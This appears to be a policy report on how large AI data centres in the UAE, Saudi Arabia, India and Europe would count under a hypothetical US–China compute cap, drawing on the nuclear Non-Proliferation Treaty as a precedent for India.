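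Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centres in total. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) ("Gulf data centre projects move ahead despite the risks of war"). Epoch AI estimates that the first two Abu Dhabi buildings cost $7.6 billion with their chips, or $38 million per megawatt. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost nearly $230 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for 66 megawatts. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a further $667 million, which would pay for about 18 megawatts. AMD and Humain have also announced an investment of up to $10 billion across Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure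 powerhouse* (2026). Humain can borrow against what it raises, and its customers may pay for some of the chips, but the 6-gigawatt plan is still mostly an ambition.

Humain also lacks G42's easy access to chips. The July rule moved the Emirates into a group of mostly NATO members and other close American allies. Saudi Arabia is not in that group (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), and Humain still needs licences.

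| Project | Size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW, 253,000 H100-equivalents when full | Finished, in commissioning |
| Khazna data centre in Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW, 1.77 million H100-equivalents | Next phase mobilising |
| Rest of the 5-gigawatt campus | 4,000 MW | Plan under revision, sites likely to be dispersed |
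| Humain's AMD systems | Unclear | Working |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW, at least 68,000 H100-equivalents | Deployment due to begin in late 2026 |
| Humain's full plan | Over 6,000 MW | Raising money |

### Who controls Stargate UAE

If the United States and China froze frontier AI development while Stargate UAE was running, someone could still use the site to develop more advanced AI. Who could do so depends on who controls the land, the chips, the operation of the site and its use, and this control is divided among different parties.

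The Emirati government controls the land. Its police can enter the buildings, its courts can rule on who owns the machines, and it can order the electricity switched off. G42 probably owns the chips, and if so it can lease them to someone else when OpenAI's contract ends. Khazna constructs the buildings, but when the partners announced the cluster in 2025, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The operator holds the administrator accounts, assigns machines to jobs and sees how much each customer uses. OpenAI is also the user, and brings the models, training methods and staff.

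No single party therefore controls all of the breakout capacity. OpenAI could train a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi only while the Emirati government allowed it, and Washington has legal power over OpenAI wherever it works. The Emirates could keep the buildings and chips without OpenAI but would have to replace everything else. They do have their own developers. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest openly available models. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a three-hundredth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. Emirati researchers know how to train a large model, but that is different from running a cluster of this size for a single frontier run.

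At present the United States is closest to being able to use the campus for a breakout, because American companies have the staff and methods and American officials decide whether it gets more chips. Abu Dhabi can veto such use. This balance would change if the Emirates hired enough experienced researchers.

### What a seizure would gain

In a serious dispute, the Emirati government could take over the site or cut its power. Cutting the power would hurt OpenAI's customers but give the Emirates no AI capability. A takeover would give them the chips, and might also give them copies of OpenAI's models if these were on the servers and Emirati engineers could decrypt them. The models might be worth more than the chips, because under a freeze a copy of one of OpenAI's best models would bring the Emirates to the frontier, or close to it, in a day. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping its strongest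 models out of Abu Dhabi, though this would somewhat limit the services it runs there.

Washington could respond to a takeover by ordering OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw their staff, close their accounts and erase what they could reach from abroad. It could also stop further supplies of chips, spare parts and software updates, and press other suppliers to do the same. Monitoring might alert Washington to a takeover quickly, but it would not shut the data centres down. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres in February 2026.

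None of these measures would make the chips useless straight away. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, though some of those chips probably worked again after a restart. If a seized campus of 2.02 million H100-equivalents lost 9 percent a year with no replacements, it would still have about 1.5 million after three years, and a training run at the 2026 level would take 25 days instead of 19. Failures of cooling pumps, power supplies and network switches could do more damage, since one of these can stop hundreds of chips, but engineers could strip some halls for parts to keep others running.

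How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the world has stopped. If compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the campus would fall from about 2 percent of the world's total to less than 0.1 percent in those three years, and its owner would be far behind. If the frontier were frozen, the same machines would remain adequate for years. A freeze therefore weakens the threat to withhold new chips, which is the United States' main leverage over a state that already has a large stock.

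Skilled engineers would still be needed to run the chips. If Emirati engineers took six months to get the full campus working under their own software and had the methods to train a frontier model, they could finish one within seven months of the takeover. They would need about eleven months with only the first two buildings. In either case, it would take much longer if they lacked the training methods.

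### How far American operators reach

The split at Stargate UAE is common outside the United States. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public reports of 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment, to find out which governments could claim authority over them. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the *territorial principle*) and over its own citizens and companies abroad (the *nationality principle*). Both the UAE and the United States may therefore have a legal claim to direct an American company running a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

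Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18 percent of data centre projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of investment, and only 1 percent outside China. Domestic operators that were neither American nor Chinese accounted for 11 percent. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. The researchers combined their result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54 percent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the US government has some legal claim over 76 percent of the total.

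These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of that investment. The American share may be too high because Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, but it would rise to about 75 percent if the projects without a known operator followed the same pattern as the others. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on the company's cooperation and on what the host government is willing to enforce. For example, OpenAI's staff in Abu Dhabi could obey an American order to shut down only if the Emirati police did not stop them.

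By a rough calculation from the same figures, American companies operate about 22 percent of the world's computing capacity outside the United States, equal to two-fifths of all the capacity located there. Chinese companies operate about half a percent of the world's capacity outside China. If each country's cap covered only machines on its own territory, American companies would have far more compute outside their cap than Chinese companies would, so Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement.

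### One campus under four counting rules

An agreement's counting rule determines whether it includes a data centre like Stargate UAE. G42 also has machines in the opposite situation in the United States, where its company Core42 has 60 megawatts of capacity, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). Core42 offers this capacity for both training and running frontier models. The table compares both cases with a hypothetical one in which a Chinese developer rents capacity in a data centre that a Malaysian company owns and runs.

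| Rule | Stargate UAE | Core42's sites in the United States | Chinese developer renting in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Outside both caps | American cap | Outside both caps |
| Owner | G42's chips outside both caps | Core42's chips outside both caps | Outside both caps |
| Operator | American cap, if OpenAI and Oracle run it | Outside both caps, if Core42 runs them | Outside both caps |
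| User | American cap | Depends on the customer | Chinese cap |

If the agreement allowed each party 10 million H100-equivalents and counted only the chips on that party's territory, American developers could use 10 million at home and another 2.02 million in Abu Dhabi, a fifth more than the cap is meant to allow. Each further campus abroad would add to that total, so the cap would encourage developers to build data centres in third states. Those states would then have more chips on their soil that they could seize.

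An owner rule is even easier to avoid, because nobody has to move the chips. An American company could sell its chips to a foreign investment fund and rent them back the next day. If G42 owned three-quarters of Stargate UAE and Oracle the rest, about 500,000 H100-equivalents would count as American and 1.5 million would not, even if OpenAI used all of them for the same work. The July export rule, by contrast, gives G42 a reason to become American, since doing so would let it keep its access to chips. Under an owner rule, that change would add as many as 2 million H100-equivalents to America's count.

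Under an operator rule, a company could stay under its cap by hiring a foreign firm to run its machines. This might not appeal to developers, who do not like to hand control of a frontier training cluster to outsiders. But the operator matters under any rule, because it has the records. Richardson and colleagues draw on earlier proposals that governments use operators to record who is computing, check developers' declarations and enforce limits.

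Counting compute by user removes the gain from moving it abroad. OpenAI's 2.02 million would count as American whether they were in Abu Dhabi or Texas. Developers would instead have an incentive to conceal who is using the compute, for example by renting through shell companies or splitting a project among many small accounts. To detect this, inspectors would need access to contracts and usage records in a country that has not signed the agreement.

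Averaging each user's compute over a year would leave another gap in the agreement, because a 19-day frontier run on the finished campus would count as only about 105,000 H100-equivalents. To close this gap, negotiators would have to count the most compute a user holds at any moment, or separately limit the total operations in a training run.

The user rule also does not count computing power that G42 or an Emirati ministry uses for itself, because the Emirates have no cap. The problem would get worse if the Emirates seized the campus from OpenAI. They would keep its 2.02 million H100-equivalents, which would no longer count towards America's total, and American companies could add the same amount at home without breaking the agreement.

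A stricter rule would count a data centre against a party if it was in that party's territory or if its owner, operator or main user came from there. This would remove most reasons to rearrange contracts, and it would count Stargate UAE and Core42's American sites as American. It would sometimes count the same machines twice, such as when a Chinese company rented from an American operator, but the parties could agree to count those only against the user's country. The rule would still miss data centres with no link to either party.

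### Chinese companies renting abroad

Malaysia's example shows how the same opening would work for China. American export rules already treat ownership and rental differently. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but a Malaysian company can buy them and sell computing time. The May guidance did not require data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. According to the July rule, the department enforced its worldwide licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, which do not include Malaysia, and for companies whose parents are in Macau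 or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. In November the department moved against rentals as well.

The review by Richardson and colleagues could not detect such rentals because it records data centres' operators but not their customers. Its figure of 1 percent for Chinese operators abroad could be correct even if Chinese developers were renting much more.

Washington would presumably insist on a user rule for China, since only a user rule covers rentals. Chinese negotiators would then ask for the same rule at Stargate UAE. They might also argue that if rented compute counts against China's cap, Chinese companies should be legally allowed to rent it, which the United States currently tries to prevent. A treaty that counted this compute would be hard to reconcile with export controls that forbid it, so negotiators would probably have to agree on how many foreign machines each side may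 use as well as how to count them.

### Whether the deals bind the Gulf to Washington

American officials present the Gulf deals as a way to keep the region's AI on American technology and away from China, and the Emirates have made concessions. Reuters reports that they agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. G42 removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. According to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg, G42's leaders have had early discussions about letting American firms buy more than half of the company, which would preserve its access to chips after April 2027. The war has probably made the Emirates more dependent on the United States. The campus is beside a base that hosts American troops, and the new designs include missile interceptors.

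The opposing argument is that Washington is helping to create a new power in AI, and that its influence will decline as the chips arrive. Withholding a licence does not recover chips already delivered. The July rule also gave up some of Washington's remaining influence. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate licences for companies like G42. Those licences had been contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. The UAE is the only country in the favoured group outside the multilateral export control regimes.

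Some critics doubt that G42 has cut its ties with China. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cites American intelligence warnings about the company and its chief executive, Peng Xiao. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cites reported concerns that technology could reach China. She also objects that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. These claims come from political opponents and do not show that G42 has passed chips to China. But if the financial tie influenced American decisions, Washington might be slower to use its power over licences when it needed to.

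Saudi Arabia has made fewer visible commitments. In data from 2024, Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries, including Saudi Arabia. Humain depends on American chips for now and has little working capacity, so the kingdom is a less pressing concern than the Emirates. If it builds even a fifth of its planned 6 gigawatts, it will have more capacity than Stargate UAE.

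The evidence suggests that the deals will bind the Emirates to Washington for the next year or so. Most of the chips have yet to arrive, G42 needs a decision by April, and American companies hold the methods. By 2028 or 2029, once the cluster is full, the Emirates would have much less to lose from a refusal, particularly if a freeze had made newer chips unnecessary.

Close ties between the Emirates and the United States would reassure Washington about the Emirates but worry Beijing. If American companies bought control of G42 while OpenAI ran and used its largest cluster, Stargate UAE, Chinese negotiators could reasonably call the cluster an American reserve and ask to count all of it towards the American total, much as the Soviet Union asked to count the missiles of America's allies. If the Emirates kept their distance from Washington, Beijing would have less reason to count the cluster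 as American, but the American and Chinese governments would both have more reason to worry about what the Emirates might do with it.

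## India's compute programs and its record with treaties drawn up without it

India's known AI data centres are smaller than the one nearing completion in Abu Dhabi, but its technology industry is far larger than the Emirates'. India has also long stayed out of treaties that would make its rank permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which American and Soviet diplomats drafted in the 1960s, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons. India refused to join and later tested a bomb. This is the best precedent for how it might respond to an AI agreement between the United States and China.

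### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI program, has a budget of 104 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) for the five years from March 2024. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

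The mission buys few chips itself. Private cloud companies, including Jio and Tata Communications, rent theirs out through a government portal. The government reportedly pays about 40 percent of an approved user's bill, according to veda.ng, which has checked the mission's claims against parliamentary records. By March 2026 the companies had committed 38,231 chips (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026)). The advertised price is 65 rupees an hour, about 70 US cents, but the best chips cost more. An H100 rents for around 140 rupees an hour before the subsidy, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so a user would pay about 84.

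Of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small firms, and 36 to universities, researchers and students. The total had reached 237 by August, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). But Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the mission's chips. In October, officials told Business Standard that Indian demand was still too low and that the providers could sell computing time to customers worldwide. The public program could therefore end up hosting foreign developers, including some who want to avoid a cap at home.

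Even at full use, these chips could not support a frontier program. If all of them matched an H100 and could work together, they would take 2.7 years to complete a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. But many are slower, and they are spread over at least six cities.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that India should spend more on data, because the price of compute falls every year without public help. That criticism is fair while the frontier keeps moving, since cheaper chips help everyone. If the United States and China froze the frontier, however, falling prices would bring it a little closer to India's reach each year.

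### Private data centres and their users

The most important site under Indian control is in Jamnagar, Gujarat, where Reliance Industries, Jio's parent company, plans to open its first 120 megawatts by the end of 2026. Reliance says the site could reach more than 200,000 H100-equivalents (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*). It appears to base this figure on running models, where new chips have a larger advantage over the H100 than they do in training. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI uses for Abu Dhabi, 120 megawatts would power about 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run at the 2026 level in about 250 days. But Reliance intends to use the site largely for services in 22 Indian languages, for customers such as farmers and small businesses, and a long training run would compete with those services for chips.

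Reliance is also building a 168-megawatt data centre in Jamnagar that Meta will lease for its global infrastructure (The Pioneer, 2026, *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*). Google's project in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, is much larger. Google broke ground in April 2026 and expects to finish every phase within five years (Deshmukh, 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* ["Google's 1 GW AI hub in Visakhapatnam"], relaying an interview with a Google executive). The state's chief minister has set the opening for India's Independence Day in 2028 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*).

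| Project | Owner or developer | Stage in December 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, 38,231 processors | Private Indian cloud companies | Partly in use, with bidding for 10,000 more | Indian startups, researchers and government bodies |
| Government AI system in Delhi | Indian government | On order since August or earlier | Probably government bodies |
| Jamnagar, first 120 MW | Reliance | Opening due by the end of 2026 | Reliance and its customers |
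| Jamnagar, 168 MW | Reliance | Delivery due by mid-2028 | Meta |
| Visakhapatnam, about 1,000 MW | Google and AdaniConneX | Under construction, first phase due in 2028 | Google and its customers |

About nine-tenths of the megawatts in the table are for Google and Meta. Indian developers may be able to rent some of Google's capacity, since the company says the hub will support local AI services (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*), but an American company would set the terms. Google's $15 billion budget suggests that the site will fill slowly, because it would equip about 400 megawatts at Abu Dhabi's cost of $38 million per megawatt. Google designs its own chips, though, and probably pays less for them.

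Further plans are less certain. In August the Andhra Pradesh government approved another AI data centre near Visakhapatnam for 314 billion rupees, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three Indian announcements totalling 5 gigawatts. If companies built all of it by 2031, India would have a little over 1 percent of the 370 gigawatts forecast worldwide.

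India could attract much more data-centre investment if companies could build there faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, and India came fifth, behind the Emirates, the United States, Finland and Canada. If Indian projects finished a year sooner, India would rise to second. A year matters so much because chips generate no revenue until they have power. For an American site worth about $10 billion, a year's delay would cost some $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. In the same model, a delay of a year and a half from the war would drop the Emirates to fourth, and if Indian projects also finished a year sooner, India would rank first.

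The ranking measures how attractive a country is to investors and gives little indication of who would control the compute. China and Saudi Arabia are not among the ten countries, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative. Faster construction also doesn't depend on the Indian government alone. In Visakhapatnam, activists want a moratorium on new data centres until there is more evidence about their effects, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026).

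### How far behind the best Indian models are

The strongest known Indian model is probably the 105-billion-parameter one that the startup Sarvam AI launched in February 2026. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the new Indian models sometimes beat leading foreign ones on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. They are well behind in general ability. At the launch, Sarvam compared its model favourably with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was then a year old. R1 had roughly matched a model that OpenAI first showed in September 2024. This suggests a lag of about a year and a half, and nothing since then suggests it has shrunk.

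Compute explains much of the lag. veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40 percent of full speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is a fiftieth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, and not much more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. The government's whole subsidy budget so far, which *Number of Our Users* on IndiaAI's portal lists as 13.3 billion rupees, would not close the gap. If that covered 40 percent of the price of H100 time, it would support about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of one frontier training run.

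In the earlier extension of Gan's model, the third state, also a year and a half behind, needed 29 to 77 months to reach a frozen frontier, depending on how well it copied. India might take less time, because it has many more engineers than most third states and Reliance's new site could multiply its research compute.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed India's rank

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was a member, but the two chairs wrote the main drafts and presented identical texts in August 1967. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified, and so did China, which had first tested in October 1964.

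All other members had to give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In exchange, they would get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five would negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. India had asked for firmer obligations on the five. It had also lost a border war to China in 1962 and wanted protection from Chinese nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not provide. It abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty, and it has never signed.

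India came closer to meeting the cut-off than the date of its later test suggests. In October 1964 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic program, said that India could explode a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. He was probably too optimistic, but if he was right and the government had decided that month, India would have tested by the spring of 1966, and the treaty would have classed it as a nuclear-weapon state, like China.

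The United States and the Soviet Union got a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that most countries were willing to join, but India, one of the states most able to build a bomb, stayed out. India lost little at first by refusing to sign, because nuclear exporters did not yet require buyers to be members.

### From the 1974 test to the 2008 waiver

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not give international inspectors the right to check. Indian engineers had built the plant that separated the plutonium from the spent fuel.

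Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The US Congress passed a law in 1978 that required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and American fuel shipments to the Tarapur power station near Mumbai stopped soon afterwards. Seven exporting countries had begun meeting in London in 1975, and they published common rules in 1978 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part despite the Cold War, and so did France, which, like India, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 the group made inspections of all nuclear facilities a general condition of sale, which closed most of the remaining routes for new sales to India.

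The exporters lost sales and struggled to act together. France took over the supply of fuel to Tarapur, and China and Russia later sold some too. India lost much more, mainly in electricity. Its planners wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had under 3,000. Technical problems and a shortage of money also held it back. The embargo did not end the weapons program, and Indian engineers learned to build their own reactors, including a larger one for making plutonium.

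In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which made its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. The next year governments finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India objected that this was an attempt to pressure it into joining, and refused. The test ban has still not taken effect, partly because of India's refusal. In May 1998 India tested five more devices, and Pakistan held its own tests within weeks. India's rivalry with its neighbours and a new nationalist government both contributed to its decision, but the test ban had also given its leaders reason to think they would soon lose the chance to test.

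Washington imposed sanctions and lifted most of them in 2001. By 2005 the Bush administration wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and offered it civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, granted the waiver needed for that trade in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others objected. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, to control its own nuclear exports and to continue its voluntary pause on testing. It did not have to sign either treaty, limit its arsenal or stop making plutonium for weapons.

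The waiver helped India quickly. Its reactors had been running at about half their capacity for lack of uranium, and within a few years they reached about 80 percent. India now has 8.78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB. The exporting countries gained inspections at more sites and a closer partnership with India, but American companies have yet to build a reactor there under the deal. The exporters also weakened their own rule, and China later built at least four more reactors for Pakistan. Critics of the waiver pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

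### What the cut-off date did

The fixed date was easy to check, and because it had already passed when the two chairs presented their drafts, no government could rush to test before it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. Most governments accepted the lower status, often because an ally protected them or because they did not want a bomb.

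The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff gave India no reward for restraint, because no amount of good conduct between then and its 1974 test could have made it a recognised nuclear power. Changing the definition would need the consent of all five recognised powers, which makes it practically impossible. Nuclear exporters therefore had to exclude India or make an exception for it. They excluded it for 34 years, then allowed it most of the trade that treaty members enjoy, even though it had not signed the treaty. India still lacks formal recognition as a nuclear power, and since 2016 China has helped block its application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

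A later date might not have solved the problem. India wanted to be able to match China, so it would probably have joined only as a sixth nuclear power. That would have given Pakistan even more reason to stay out.

An AI agreement would have a similar cut-off if it reserved large training runs for countries whose companies had already done them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold from Californian law, 10^26 operations, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By its estimate, even France and Canada fall short. Sarvam's reported allocation would have covered about a quarter of a run of that size. Negotiators could let countries qualify later by accepting inspections and safety tests, which would give India a reason to cooperate. But every country that qualified would add another frontier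 developer, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

Announcing the date in advance would also encourage companies to start large training runs before it. A company that expected the limit to exclude India after 2028, for example, would have a strong reason to start one in Jamnagar in 2027.

### Why chips give suppliers more leverage

By 1974 India could mine uranium, run its reactor and separate plutonium without further foreign help, but today it cannot make advanced AI chips. India's IT ministry says these processors are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, while Nvidia's H100 is made with a process that its manufacturer labels 4 nanometres. In July 2026 the cabinet approved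 another 1.27 trillion rupees for the chip industry (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), but money alone is unlikely to close that gap within ten years.

An embargo today would therefore hurt India's AI program faster than the one after 1974 hurt its weapons program. But if frontier AI stopped advancing, the chips India already had would stay useful for years, as they would in Abu Dhabi. The Canadian reactor likewise ran until 2010, decades after Canada ended its cooperation.

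India also has more to lose now. Its software companies depend heavily on American customers, and Google and Meta are paying for much of its new capacity. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals. These ties give Washington leverage over India that it lacked in 1974. But they might also make American negotiators reluctant to press India, and Beijing could see an Indian exemption as a way for Washington to keep a friendly AI industry outside the limit.

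In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close allies import advanced chips freely and set quotas for most other countries, including India, despite its partnership with the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Only months after the rule had placed India in a second tier, the Indian government expanded the IndiaAI Mission, which it now presents as a step towards self-reliance.

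AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons, since no government could download a working bomb design. Indian developers can download open models and learn from published research, even if suppliers refuse to sell them chips.

### India's position on AI limits

India does not appear to have taken an official position on a US–China limit on AI. In its statements on AI, it has put access first. Before India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its Press Information Bureau listed the aims of a working group that India led with Egypt and Kenya. The first was to make AI resources affordable and accessible "as global public goods", and the second was to build AI infrastructure across many countries. At the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to serve poorer countries as well as rich ones, and named national sovereignty among the principles that should govern it.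 The closing declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and set no limits on AI development.

The AI guidelines that India's IT ministry published in November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and do not propose a separate AI law. India has also been wary of binding rules on military AI. In 2023 it was one of a handful of countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the subject belonged in existing talks in Geneva.

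India might still support a limit. It signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Modi has called for common international standards. But the Indian government describes compute as a public good, and it would probably object if the United States and China, which have most of the world's supply, agreed on how much others could have. It would have less reason to object if they capped only themselves, since a pause would give Indian developers time to catch up. The two countries would then need to offer India something in return for stopping at the frontier, and they would have more bargaining power before Reliance and others had installed their chips.

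## European compute, and Europe's hold on chip-making machines

The European Union announced a program of very large public AI data centres in February 2025, but by December 2026 it had not chosen a site for any of them. European developers train models on far fewer chips than their American rivals, and American companies use much of Europe's compute. Europe matters more as a supplier, because every factory that makes the most advanced AI chips needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A US–China agreement to limit chip production would therefore depend partly on the Dutch government, which would be outside the agreement.

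### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU and other participating countries buy supercomputers through EuroHPC, which oversees 19 "AI factories", computing centres that serve researchers, startups and small firms. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Running at 40 percent of full speed, it would take more than four years to complete a training run at the 2026 level of 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The next large system, Alice Recoque in France, was due in 2026 but is now due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

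The planned "gigafactories" are larger. The tender offers contracts for four medium and three large sites, each built in two phases:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

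Seven sites of the minimum size would together have 220,000 H100-equivalents after the first phase and 600,000 after the second. The first-phase total is smaller than that of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The tender counts H100-equivalents, so 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips would be enough for a large site, although *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes each site as having at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

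Bidders may build more than the minimum. The French cloud company Scaleway has announced a consortium, AION, that aims for over 288,000 H100-equivalents and about 200 megawatts, BeBeez reports. The Commission hopes to mobilise €30 billion for the seven sites. At Epoch AI's estimated price for Abu Dhabi, that would buy roughly a million H100-equivalents.

Most of that money is still uncertain. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion, and the EU and national governments up to €10 billion. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The public money buys computing time once a site is running, so the companies must raise the money for construction themselves and find other customers.

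### How the dates slipped

The earlier plan was for five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. That month, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. This is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, more than the minimum for the first phase of all seven European sites.

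The EU adopted the necessary regulation in January 2026. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call for tenders in "February 2026 or later", and it opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. In October the deadline was extended to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) ("Europe extends the deadline for AI gigafactories") reported that no bids had arrived when the deadline was extended, though bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

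EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced on 5 November that the deadline for medium sites had moved to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures. Bids for the large sites are due by 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) ("Brussels extends the call for the EU's AI gigafactories"). One bidder for a large site is a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Telefónica and Banco Santander. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

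The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening. That looks optimistic, because a winner has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start operations. A consortium that signed in April 2027 and took the full 18 months would open in October 2028. The second phase can take another 12 months after the EU releases its funding, so the full 600,000 H100-equivalents are unlikely before 2029.

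### Private and national sites

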